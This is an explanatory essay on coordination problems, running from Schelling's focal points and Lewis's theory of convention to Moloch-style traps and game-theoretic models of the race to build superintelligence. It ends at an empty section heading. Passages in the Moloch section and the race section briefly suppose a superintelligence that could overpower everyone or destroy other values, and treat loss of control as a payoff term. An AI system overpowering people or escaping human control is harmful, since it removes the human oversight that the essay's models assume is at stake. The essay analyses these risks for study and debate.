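# Coordination problems, from Schelling's focal points to the AI race

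## What a coordination problem is and how people solve one

A coordination problem is a situation in which people want their choices to fit together but nobody can bring that about alone. Drivers approaching each other on a narrow road face one, as do people choosing a language, a currency or a place to meet. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The philosopher David Lewis defined them exactly in *Convention* (1969) to explain how a language can rest on convention when nobody explicitly agreed to it.

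Suppose Ana and Ben have to meet in a city today, but they never agreed where and can't contact each other. The only plausible places are the station and the park, and neither of them cares which, so long as they meet. Game theorists write this as a table of payoffs, which are numbers that record how much each person likes each outcome. Ana chooses the row and Ben chooses the column, and Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

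| | Ben: station | Ben: park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: park** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, because Ana or Ben would drop from 1 to 0 by going to the park instead. Both going to the park is another, for the same reason. The two cells where they miss each other are not equilibria, because either of them could have done better by going to the other place. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and all the players may prefer another outcome that they could reach only by changing their choices together.

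### Three games

The same table describes two drivers choosing a side of the road if "left" replaces the station and "right" replaces the park. This is a game of pure coordination because the two players get the same payoff in every cell. Either side works if both drivers choose it. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, then switched to the right.

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters in a wilderness can each catch a hare alone and eat badly, or catch a stag together and eat well, but the stag escapes if even one of them deserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a two-person version these numbers:

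| | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ana: hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to hare gets 1 instead of 2. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to stag alone gets 0 instead of 1. Both players prefer the stag, and only doubt about each other can keep them from it. If Ana thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 2*p* to her on average and hunting hare is worth 1 for certain, so she should hunt stag if *p* is above one half.

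How confident a player must be in her partner depends on the payoffs. In one of Lewis's examples, a player gets 3 if both try for the better equilibrium and −26 if she tries alone. If she holds back, she gets 1 if the other player does too, and 0 otherwise. If *p* is the probability that her partner tries, she does better by trying only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) exceeds 1 − *p*, which means she must be more than 90 percent sure of her partner. The number of people also matters. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to split a fortune equally among a thousand men if each sends $10, but who keeps whatever arrives if even one does not. Everyone would gain if everyone paid, but Lewis would keep his $10.

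In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately. Lewis's payoffs for it, which one can read as years in prison with a minus sign in front, are these:

| | Ben: stay silent | Ben: confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: stay silent** | −2, −2 | −10, −1 |
| **Ana: confess** | −1, −10 | −8, −8 |

Ana does better by confessing whether Ben stays silent (−1 against −2) or confesses (−8 against −10). Ben is in the same position, so both confess and get −8, although both would rather have had −2. Ana gains 1 by confessing if Ben is silent and 2 if he is not, so her average gain is 2 − *p*, where *p* is now the probability that he stays silent. Unlike in the stag hunt, no value of *p* brings this gain to zero, so Ana does better by confessing even if she is certain that Ben will stay silent.

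Lewis's definition excludes this game. He defines a coordination problem as a situation in which coincidence of interests predominates and there are at least two "proper coordination equilibria". Coincidence of interests predominates, roughly, when the players' payoffs within any one cell differ little compared with the differences between cells. A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which, in addition, no player would have been better off if any one of the others had acted differently. It is proper if each player strictly prefers their own choice, given what the others do. Lewis requires at least two such equilibria because a single one is more or less trivial to find when there is no serious conflict of interests.

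The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet Lewis's definition of a coordination problem. In its only equilibrium both prisoners confess, and each would have been better off if the other had kept silent. Their interests also conflict, since when only one confesses, their payoffs differ by 9, the largest difference between any two numbers in the table. The stag hunt does meet the definition, and Lewis includes it among his eleven opening examples. Popular writers often use "coordination problem" more loosely, for any case in which separate choices produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one. This looser sense includes the prisoner's dilemma.

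The two senses call for different remedies. Stag hunters need assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that the others will cooperate, and they can get it by talking. Lewis observes that people in a coordination problem need not even bind themselves. Each can declare a present intention and keep the right to change plans, because once the others act on that declaration, the person who made it does best by carrying it out. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the same declarations give nobody a reason to stay silent, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for confessing or a promise that its maker would hate to break.

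Repetition can help people cooperate. The economist Robert Sugden argues that players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely could settle into a form of tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does and punishes a defection for a fixed period. The prospect of punishment then weighs against the gain from defecting, which it can't do when people play only once.

### Focal points

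Ana and Ben have no conflict but still do not know where to go. Ana wants to go wherever Ben goes. Ben will go where he expects Ana to go, so she has to work out what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. The payoffs cannot break the tie, because they are the same at either meeting place. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory meant to select equilibria by rationality alone. Under that theory, each player in a game like this one chooses at random. Two players choosing this way will meet half the time if there are two places, and one time in ten if there are ten.

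Schelling asked subjects to name a time and place to meet a friend in New York City on a given day, without conferring beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. One o'clock would have worked as well as noon, and other places would have worked too, but noon and Grand Central stand out, and the subjects could expect each other to see that. Focal point is Schelling's term for a solution that people pick without communicating because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it. Another of his examples is a couple who lose each other in a department store. In the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, each of them looks for a place so obvious that each will be sure it is "obvious" to both.

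A focal point does not have to be a good solution. Lewis says it could even be uniquely bad, as long as it is unique in a way that people will notice and expect each other to notice. The same features also have to stand out to everyone. If one option is the biggest and another is the oldest, the players must give size and age similar weight, or they will confidently choose different options.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that salience, the property of standing out, gives nobody a reason to act. Ana gains nothing by going to Grand Central, however conspicuous it is, unless Ben goes there too. Lewis's answer is that people may have a slight tendency to pick the conspicuous option when they have nothing better to go on. They may also expect that tendency in each other, and expect each other to expect it. Each of these expectations is a reason to go to Grand Central, and together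 they can be enough to make both of them go. The tendency need not even be real, as long as people expect it in each other. We still need psychology to explain why people find the same things conspicuous, because analyzing the payoffs can't do that.

### From precedent to convention

Most coordination problems are familiar to the people who face them. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Both people wanted to reconnect, so one had to call while the other waited. Residents soon settled into a practice where the original caller called back. It would have worked almost as well if the person who had been called did it, or the older of the two. Newcomers heard about the practice or picked it up, and it lasted about a decade, until the cutoff ended.

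Lewis treats precedent as a kind of salience, in which one equilibrium stands out because people reached it last time. A single precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose Ana phoned Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and Ana called back. Today Ben phones Ana and the line drops again. "Do what we did before" could mean that Ana calls back, or that the original caller, now Ben, calls back. Several precedents together are less ambiguous, since usually only one description fits all of them. People then conform because they expect others to, and each time they do, they add to the evidence for that expectation, so the pattern sustains itself.

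Lewis's first definition of a convention has three conditions. His later, fuller definition has five, and it applies to a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation.

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. (Lewis later loosens this to allow exceptions.)
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver who has seen thousands of American cars on the right, and hardly any on the left, can infer that the stranger coming the other way has seen much the same.
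3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions, which keeps out games of serious conflict.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, on condition that at least all but one do. Lewis describes partygoers who want to dress like the majority but would also like to have a differently dressed minority to sneer at. If they all turn up dressed alike they are in equilibrium, yet by his definition they have no convention.
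5. Some incompatible regularity exists that everyone would prefer everyone to follow on the same terms. For driving on the right, it is driving on the left.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary: people could have done something else and managed about as well. It also creates a problem in the stag hunt. Under Lewis's first definition, even hunting hares separately is a convention. But a hunter who has gone after hares does not care whether anyone else does, so hare hunting does not meet the fuller definition. The philosopher Seumas Miller points out that hunting stag then has no conventional alternative, so it cannot be a convention either, although it looks like one. He concludes that Lewis should drop the condition.

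None of the conditions involves a contract or a punishment. *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention* (Amadae, 2011) traces Lewis's interest in these games partly to the hope of showing how an institution can hold together without either. Lewis admits that police fine people for driving on the wrong side of the road, but he thinks the fines make little difference, because he would drive on the left if everyone else did, with or without a highway patrol.

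Lewis also requires that it be common knowledge in the population that all five conditions hold. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late. Each may think that the others don't know. When one student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

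The difference can change what people do, even if the announcement tells them nothing new. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. Everyone already knows that somebody is messy. The cook says so aloud and keeps ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons, "If the other had seen only clean faces, they would have wiped at the first ring. They must have seen a messy face, and it can only be mine." Both wipe their faces at the second ring.

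Common knowledge in Lewis's sense consists of reasons to believe, which people can have without ever forming the beliefs. This answers the objection that no human being can hold an endless stack of beliefs about beliefs. Lewis agrees that nobody can, and doubts that people often have expectations beyond about the fourth layer. Common knowledge starts from something public, such as an announcement in a room that the teacher will be late. The announcement gives everyone there reason to believe that it took place, that everyone has reason to believe it took place, and that the teacher will be late. If the people in the room also share standards of inference and background information, and have reason to think they do, every further layer follows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the layers are a chain of logical consequences that nobody has to work through.

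This removes the infinite stack, but people act on what they actually believe, so Lewis still needs them to draw the first few conclusions, and to draw the same ones. Some theorists prefer to leave out the reasoning altogether. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher, uses models from evolutionary biology in which more successful strategies become more common in a population. In certain signalling games, these models nearly always end in a shared code, and chance determines which one. Sugden replies that such explanations, at least where people learn from experience, assume that everyone extrapolates from the past in the same way. If a partner has always done one thing until now, the pattern might be "always that" or "that until today, then the other". People have to find the same continuation natural in order to coordinate, so these explanations still depend on salience.

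### When a shared interest is not enough

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put a large stag hunt into the laboratory. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, sets out the design and the results in detail. The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16. In each round every subject chose an "effort" from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and afterwards the experimenters announced the lowest effort in the group. A subject earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Some of the resulting payoffs, in dollars:

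| Own effort | Group's lowest is 7 | Group's lowest is 4 | Group's lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Every player does best when everyone chooses 7. Choices varied widely in the first round and then fell. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the subjects were choosing 1, and it was the most common choice in every group. They were earning about 70 cents a round, when they could have earned $1.30 if everyone had chosen 7.

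Reasonable people can end up there, as a simplified game with only efforts 1 and 7 shows. Effort 1 always pays 70 cents. Effort 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else chooses it and 10 cents if anyone does not, so it is the better choice only if a player thinks it more likely than not that *all* the others will choose 7. With one partner, the player needs to think the chance that the partner will choose 7 is just over 50 percent. With 14 others who choose independently, the chance for each must be about 95 percent. When the experimenters put subjects into fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90 percent reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. This suggests that the fixed pairs succeeded partly because subjects kept the same partner, as well as because each had only one.

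Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, each player's uncertainty about what the others will do. Another stage of the experiment makes it hard to believe that the students had misunderstood the game. After the first series, the experimenters removed the 10-cent charge for effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. In the first round without the charge, 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. The experimenters then restored the charge, and within five rounds 84 percent were choosing 1. On Lewis's account, the nearly unanimous choice of 7 might have served as a precedent. But the experimenters generally announced only the group's lowest effort, so a single low choice could hide all the high ones. The subjects also had an older precedent from the first series, which had exactly the same payoffs.

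## How groups get stuck in outcomes that nobody wants

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, argue that much of society is stuck like the students in the Texas experiment. People can see a better arrangement, but nobody can bring it about alone.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) starts from a poem by Allen Ginsberg that blames the evils of modern civilization on Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it. He doesn't believe Moloch exists, but describing the system as if it were a person helps him show that nobody is in charge of it.

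He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. If the citizens all expect each other to enforce the rules, each is best off obeying, even though they all hate the system.

Most of his other examples are what he calls multipolar traps, competitions in which each rival must sacrifice something else it values to keep up, until all have lost it. Suppose families are bidding for houses near good schools. One family takes a second job and can now outbid its neighbors, so they take second jobs too. There are no more houses than before, so each family ends up with the house it would have had anyway, but has less time at home with its children. If only one family gives up its second job, it loses the house.

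Nobody has to decide to make the sacrifice. Alexander describes an island that can feed ten thousand rats, some of which compose art. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that revives it dies out. Many writers on AI describe the competition between developers as this kind of trap.

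### The fish farm

Alexander gives a numerical example of one such trap in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of libertarianism that he wrote some years earlier and reposted with a warning that it no longer fully reflects his views. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from each farm lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

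If nobody filters, each farm loses $1,000 to pollution and earns nothing. If everybody filters, each earns $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. The same arithmetic gives a farmer's monthly profit in other cases:

| Other farms without filters | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
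|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $699 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

In every row the farmer earns $299 more without the filter, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Switching off a filter also costs the other farms a total of $999, but the farmer who switches it off bears none of that loss. Once 300 others have stopped filtering, even a polluter earns less than the $700 everyone had at the start, yet he would still lose $299 by turning his own filter back on.

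Steve then persuades the farmers to sign a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the others begin to copy him. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. With these numbers, a reliable fine of $300 a month would be enough to make farmers use filters. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't solve the problem, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

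The blogger José Luis Ricón objects, in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish. Ricón thinks the conclusion would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. People cooperate with their friends and families, and he cites Khadjavi and Lange (2013) as evidence that even real prisoners often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But in the lake example, five percent concern for others is too little. If a farmer counts each dollar the others lose as five cents of his own, their $999 loss counts as about $50, which is less than the $299 he gains by turning off his filter. He would have to count each of their dollars as about 30 cents to keep it on. Competition also works against unselfish farmers, because one who goes on filtering after everyone else has stopped loses $299 a month and is the first to go bankrupt.

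Ricón has a better answer, a contract in which every farmer promises to filter. The promise binds only if all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who later breaks it. Signing is safe because the contract lapses if anyone refuses. If everyone else has signed, the last farmer raises his profit from zero to $700 by signing. Lewis's millionaire offered no such protection, since he kept the $10 of everyone who had paid.

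Mike can no longer enjoy a clean lake without signing, but he can demand money for his signature. If each of the others pays him $100 a month, he makes $100,600 and they make $600 each. Ricón admits this, and leaves it to the courts to decide whether Mike had a right to pollute. Any of the thousand farmers could try the same thing, which makes unanimous contracts hard to reach in large groups.

Alexander had already considered the claim that the farmers would simply agree among themselves. "Empirically, no," he answers, citing the cod fishery off Canada's Atlantic coast. The fishermen worried about warnings that the stock would collapse, but none wanted to catch less while competitors took the difference, and the fishery collapsed. He says fisheries with government quotas have done much better.

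The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying groups that managed shared resources more successfully than the cod fishery. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people would ruin any resource they shared unless they privatized it completely or a government controlled it. Ostrom had already seen groundwater users near Los Angeles work out a system for sharing the water, according to *The miracle of the commons* (2023), which summarizes an essay by Michelle Nijhuis. She went on to study Swiss cattle herders, Japanese forest dwellers and Philippine irrigators who managed resources together. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes research on arrangements that belong to neither "the market" nor "the state".

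Her cases show that a lake can be saved without a king. They are weaker evidence that people cooperate when cheating would benefit them, because resource users can change the payoffs themselves. A commenter on Ricón's post gives the example of the Port Lameron Harbor fishery, where local fishers claim eleven miles of coast and defend it against outsiders. Alexander's account allows for this, since he counts guilds, friendships and religions among the institutions that keep people out of traps. They too combine rules with some way of punishing people who break them. He and Ricón mostly disagree about who should enforce the rules.

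### What holds the traps back

If traps like these are common, it is puzzling that life is as good as it is. Alexander offers four explanations and thinks technology could undermine each of them.

| What restrains competition | Alexander's example | How technology could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | The first animals to find a dead whale have more food than they need | Digital minds could copy themselves until they had used up any surplus |
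| Physical limits | Slaves who get no food or sleep produce less | Drugs could reduce the need for rest, and robots have none |
| Rewards for serving people | A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers | Robots could replace the workers, who would then have no wages to spend as customers |
| Coordination | Governments make laws and punish people who break them | Untraceable markets could escape the law, and a superintelligence could overpower everyone |

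He thinks coordination is the only good reason of the four, and acknowledges that the internet can help people organize. The other three make the present a "dream time", a phrase he borrows from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people can pursue art and philosophy without losing out to rivals who don't.

Alexander wants to end the competition altogether. A monarch could do that within one country, but everyone would then depend on the monarch's whims, and the country would still have to compete with its neighbors. So he hopes for a ruler with no rivals anywhere, in the form of a benevolent superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. If one such system improved itself fast enough to leave all others behind, it could suppress competition permanently, and if it shared human values, those values could flourish. A system with some other goal would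 destroy everything else in pursuit of that goal. Ricón replies that this plan requires people to solve two hard problems, building the system and making it benevolent. He would rather rely on many overlapping human institutions and a little altruism.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most have turned out far better than the theory predicts. Few employers pay only the minimum wage, most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on the military, and scientists have worked together to expose bad statistics. Mowshowitz thinks people who despair treat every contest as if it were perfect competition. In a perfectly competitive market, many firms sell identical products and new ones can enter freely, so prices fall to the cost of production and firms have nothing left to spend on other values. Few real markets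 are like that. Governments that compete for business don't always race to the bottom either. Ricón cites Wheeler (2001), who found no such race in air pollution, although Olney (2013) found some evidence of one in employment protection.

Alexander could accept most of this, since he too says the present is unusually safe. But Mowshowitz adds that life contained plenty of value even before people escaped subsistence, which spare resources can't explain. Mowshowitz does concede that in the long run none of this would hold against a sufficiently powerful AI.

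Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the long-term future, questions whether strong competition has to destroy every other value. In *Moloch*, he says this depends on whether a competitor can win by excelling at one thing or needs a minimum of several. A politician who can win on appearance alone will drop the substance, but has to keep some of both if different voters demand each. Armstrong also thinks that technology can protect people by spreading information. Alexander imagines coffee growers adopting a pesticide that makes their customers ill without them knowing why, which would be harder to keep secret if people had better information.

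Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* develops the long-run worry more carefully. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He names three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders. A strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its rivals, which Alexander dismisses when he says that no wall is high enough to keep competition out.

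Suppose an evolutionary future is certain if all three are missing. Its probability is then at least the product of three chances: that the first is missing, that the second is missing given that the first is, and that the third is missing given that both others are. Someone who puts each of these at 50 percent has to accept a probability of at least 12.5 percent. Assadi also explains why recent history may be too encouraging. Income per person can't grow forever if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. And technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out practices that put a country at a disadvantage. If he is right, Mowshowitz's list shows only that the traps are weak today, not that they will stay weak.

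### Inadequate equilibria

*Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) focuses more on why existing institutions fail. Its main example is the care of infants who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. The standard American formula took its fat from soybean oil. In a trial that Yudkowsky quotes, 18 of 49 infants on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. In 2012 only one hospital in the United States could supply a correct formula, and in 2016 doctors still needed special permission to use the fish-oil product.

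Yudkowsky traces such failures to three causes. Sometimes the people who decide would gain little from doing better. A large study might have settled the question about fish oil, but few people had much reason to run or fund one, because scientists give most of the credit to whoever first reports a discovery. In other cases, decision-makers can't tell whom to believe. Someone who knows that infants are dying needlessly has to compete with everyone else who demands attention, much as the honest seller of a good used car struggles to prove it has no hidden defects. The third cause, which Yudkowsky emphasizes most, is inferior equilibria, in which people are stuck in one Nash equilibrium when another would be better for them.

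Academic journals are his example of an inferior equilibrium. Researchers send their best papers to the most prestigious journals because universities look there when they hire, and universities look there because the best papers are there. A good new journal starts without papers or readers, so authors and readers each wait for the other to switch. Meanwhile, publishers such as Elsevier can charge high prices for journals that volunteers edit and review.

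Suppose publishing in the journal everyone uses now is worth 1 to a researcher, publishing in a better journal is worth 2 if everyone moves to it, and publishing where nobody looks is worth nothing. If she thinks the others will all move with probability *p* and otherwise all stay, moving is worth 2*p* to her and staying is worth 1 − *p*, so she should move if *p* is above one third. At the lake, by contrast, a farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter, whatever he expects the others to do.

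The journals are a bad convention, which researchers could end by all switching at once. Yudkowsky says this has happened in a few fields, where an entire editorial board resigned and founded a new journal, and researchers sent their papers there instead. One of his characters suggests a system like the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, in which people pledge to act only if enough others pledge too. Ricón's contract for the lake works the same way until it is signed. The fish farmers then need a court to hold them to it, whereas the researchers need no enforcement because no author gains by going back alone once everyone has moved.

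In *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, the blogger Martin Sustrik complains that Yudkowsky explains bad equilibria very well but proposes no solutions. In Sustrik's reading of the book, a parent may be able to find the right medicine for one child, but nobody can fix the system. This criticism is a little harsh given the pledges, although Yudkowsky himself notes that scientists lack the customs and software to organize them.

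### Several problems under one name

Ricón also accuses Alexander of mixing several problems together. He finds a "Pantheon of Molochs" in the essay, including ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the flaws of human biology. One of Alexander's examples is an auction whose odd rules can lead somebody to pay $10 for a one-dollar bill. Ricón says people would stay out of it if someone explained the rules. Another is Las Vegas, which Alexander attributes partly to quirks in the brain's reward system. Ricón thinks Alexander makes his case with familiar problems that people know how to solve, then applies the same pessimism to superintelligence and digital minds, which are different kinds of problems.

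Alexander thinks that in each trap, competitors give up something they value for an advantage that disappears once everyone has it. He also separates ten cases of intense competition, which can drive everyone down to subsistence, from four milder ones, such as education and science, in which people merely fail to improve things. But his principle doesn't cover the citizens who shock themselves, because they aren't competing for anything. They are following a bad convention, and if they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. Ricón suggests they could escape if a family admitted over dinner that the system is absurd, then told its friends, until the disagreement became common knowledge. This can work because the citizens need only confidence in each other, though whoever speaks first risks death if the family is loyal to the rules. Fish farmers who had the same conversation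 would each still be $299 better off without a filter.

Yudkowsky comes closer to making this distinction. He finds it unsurprising that people fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when nothing enforces cooperation. He is frustrated when people can't reach a better equilibrium that would be stable once they got there. He still calls both situations coordination problems, in the loose sense.

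Calling both problems Moloch hides the fact that they need different solutions. People who confuse them may wait for a powerful authority to fix the journals when a pledge and a date would be enough, or trust a pact to protect the lake even though each signer would gain by breaking it.

Some cases are hard to classify. Alexander says that scientists would adopt stricter statistics if everyone else did, which would make loose statistics a bad convention. But if loose methods still produced more exciting results, each scientist would gain by returning to them, and journals would have to reject papers with loose statistics for as long as that incentive lasted.

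## Which game AI developers are playing

Companies and countries racing to build superintelligence may be like the fish farmers, who would each gain by breaking a pact, or like the researchers stuck with a bad journal, who would gladly move if they trusted each other to move too. Defenders of racing usually describe something closer to the fish farmers' situation. They say that if we stop, someone else will build superintelligence and we will be worse off.

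### The racing argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realize that economic and military dominance was at stake, and would conclude that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expected any treaty to be unstable because each side could easily break out of it, would have an incentive to do so, and would fear that the other side would.

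If a country would gain by building even while its rival kept to the treaty, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it would build only for fear that its rival would, the race is a stag hunt, and assurance that the rival won't build could be enough to stop it.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8, and a rival with 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0. The stronger team must keep its safety below 0.3 to win, so if safety equals the chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of disaster is above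 70 percent. Everyone's payoff in a disaster is 0, so the model can't represent a catastrophe far worse than losing the race.

### When the race is a stag hunt

The philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen models the race in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause, and the first to build it can stop the other from catching up. If the winner controls its AI, it gets *W* and the loser gets −*W*. With probability *q*, the loss-of-control risk, the winner fails to control its AI and both sides get −*D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0.

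Suppose *W* is 1 and *D* is 9, so that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The average payoffs to one side are then:

| What happens | Formula | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −*qD* | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses alone | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Building yields 0.50 rather than 0 if the other side pauses, and −0.45 rather than −1.40 if it builds. Both therefore build and get −0.45, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, building is still better if the other side builds, but pausing is better if the other side pauses, which makes the game a stag hunt.

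The game changes when *q* reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), because building alone is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, the threshold is 10 percent. If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1 percent.

Hunter Ash, another defender of racing whom Papenhausen quotes, says the risk would have to be "well north of 50%" before deterrence could work. That is right only if *D* is no larger than *W*, that is, if human extinction is no worse than victory is good. Ash also argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, but building an uncontrollable AI and "firing" it are the same act. Papenhausen replies that the decision to use nuclear weapons has much the same structure as the decision to build superintelligence. If a first strike brings retaliation, each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. A country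 might get −2 by striking a peaceful rival and 0 by holding back, but if the rival is going to strike anyway, it might get −4 by striking too and −5 by waiting.

The payoffs also determine how much assurance each side needs in the stag hunt, though Papenhausen doesn't calculate it. Whatever the other side does, building improves a side's competitive position by (1 − *q*)*W*, because it moves that side from level to ahead or from behind to level. Building adds *qD* of danger only if the other side pauses, because otherwise the other side is already creating that danger. So a side should pause only if it thinks the other will pause with a probability above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, that threshold is 81 percent when *q* is 12 percent, and 44 percent when *q* is 20 percent.

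Papenhausen points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible on the lab leaders' own estimates. But at exactly 10 percent, with *D* at 9, a side would have to be certain that its rival would cooperate. If *D* were 99, 9 percent confidence would be enough. Whether cooperation makes sense to these people therefore depends mostly on how much worse than defeat they think a catastrophe would be, and few of them have put a number on that.

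Ash also worries about how terrible it would be to lose. Papenhausen shows that this doesn't affect the threshold, because a side that builds while its rival pauses isn't at risk of losing. The severity of a loss does affect the confidence each side needs. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would still be 10 percent, but the confidence required at a *q* of 20 percent would rise from 44 to 62 percent.

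The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts *q* at 5 percent and the other at 20. The optimistic side builds regardless of what its rival does. The pessimistic side can foresee this, and it estimates its own payoff at −1.80 if it builds and −2.60 if it pauses, so it builds as well. A pause therefore requires each side to put the risk above its own threshold and to have good reason to think the other does too.

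A worse catastrophe doesn't deter a side from racing once it is sure that its rival will build. In the table, *qD* is part of that side's payoff whether or not it races, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The two results are compatible, because a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which everybody races.

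The cancellation holds only if *q* is the same with and without competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing adds danger because it sacrifices some safety for speed. Suppose a lone builder would lose control 12 percent of the time, and two competing builders 25 percent. With the same *W* and *D*, joining the race would pay −2.25 and staying out would pay −1.96. A side would then do better by pausing, even if its rival were certain to build.

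### When both sides would rather race

Some people would choose a race over a pause even if everyone could be trusted. A commenter on Papenhausen's post observes that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Another thinks most humans in charge of a superintelligence would produce a very good future in the long run, so losing the race to them might not be so bad.

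The model can represent this view if the loser's loss is smaller than the winner's gain. If the loser loses nothing, two racing sides each get (1 − *q*)/2 − 9*q* on average, which is better than the 0 they get from pausing as long as *q* is below about 5 percent. If the loser gains as much as the winner, racing is better for both at any *q* below 10 percent. Game theorists call this a deadlock. It is not a coordination problem even in the loose sense, because both sides already get the outcome they prefer and a treaty to pause would leave both worse off.

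This position is coherent, but it requires either a low risk or a fairly mild view of catastrophe. If *q* is 20 percent, then even with the gains shared equally, losing control would have to be less than four times as bad as winning is good. The position also assumes that a pause means losing the benefits. If a pause only delays them and makes them more likely to arrive safely, racing is harder to defend.

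### Leaders and laggards

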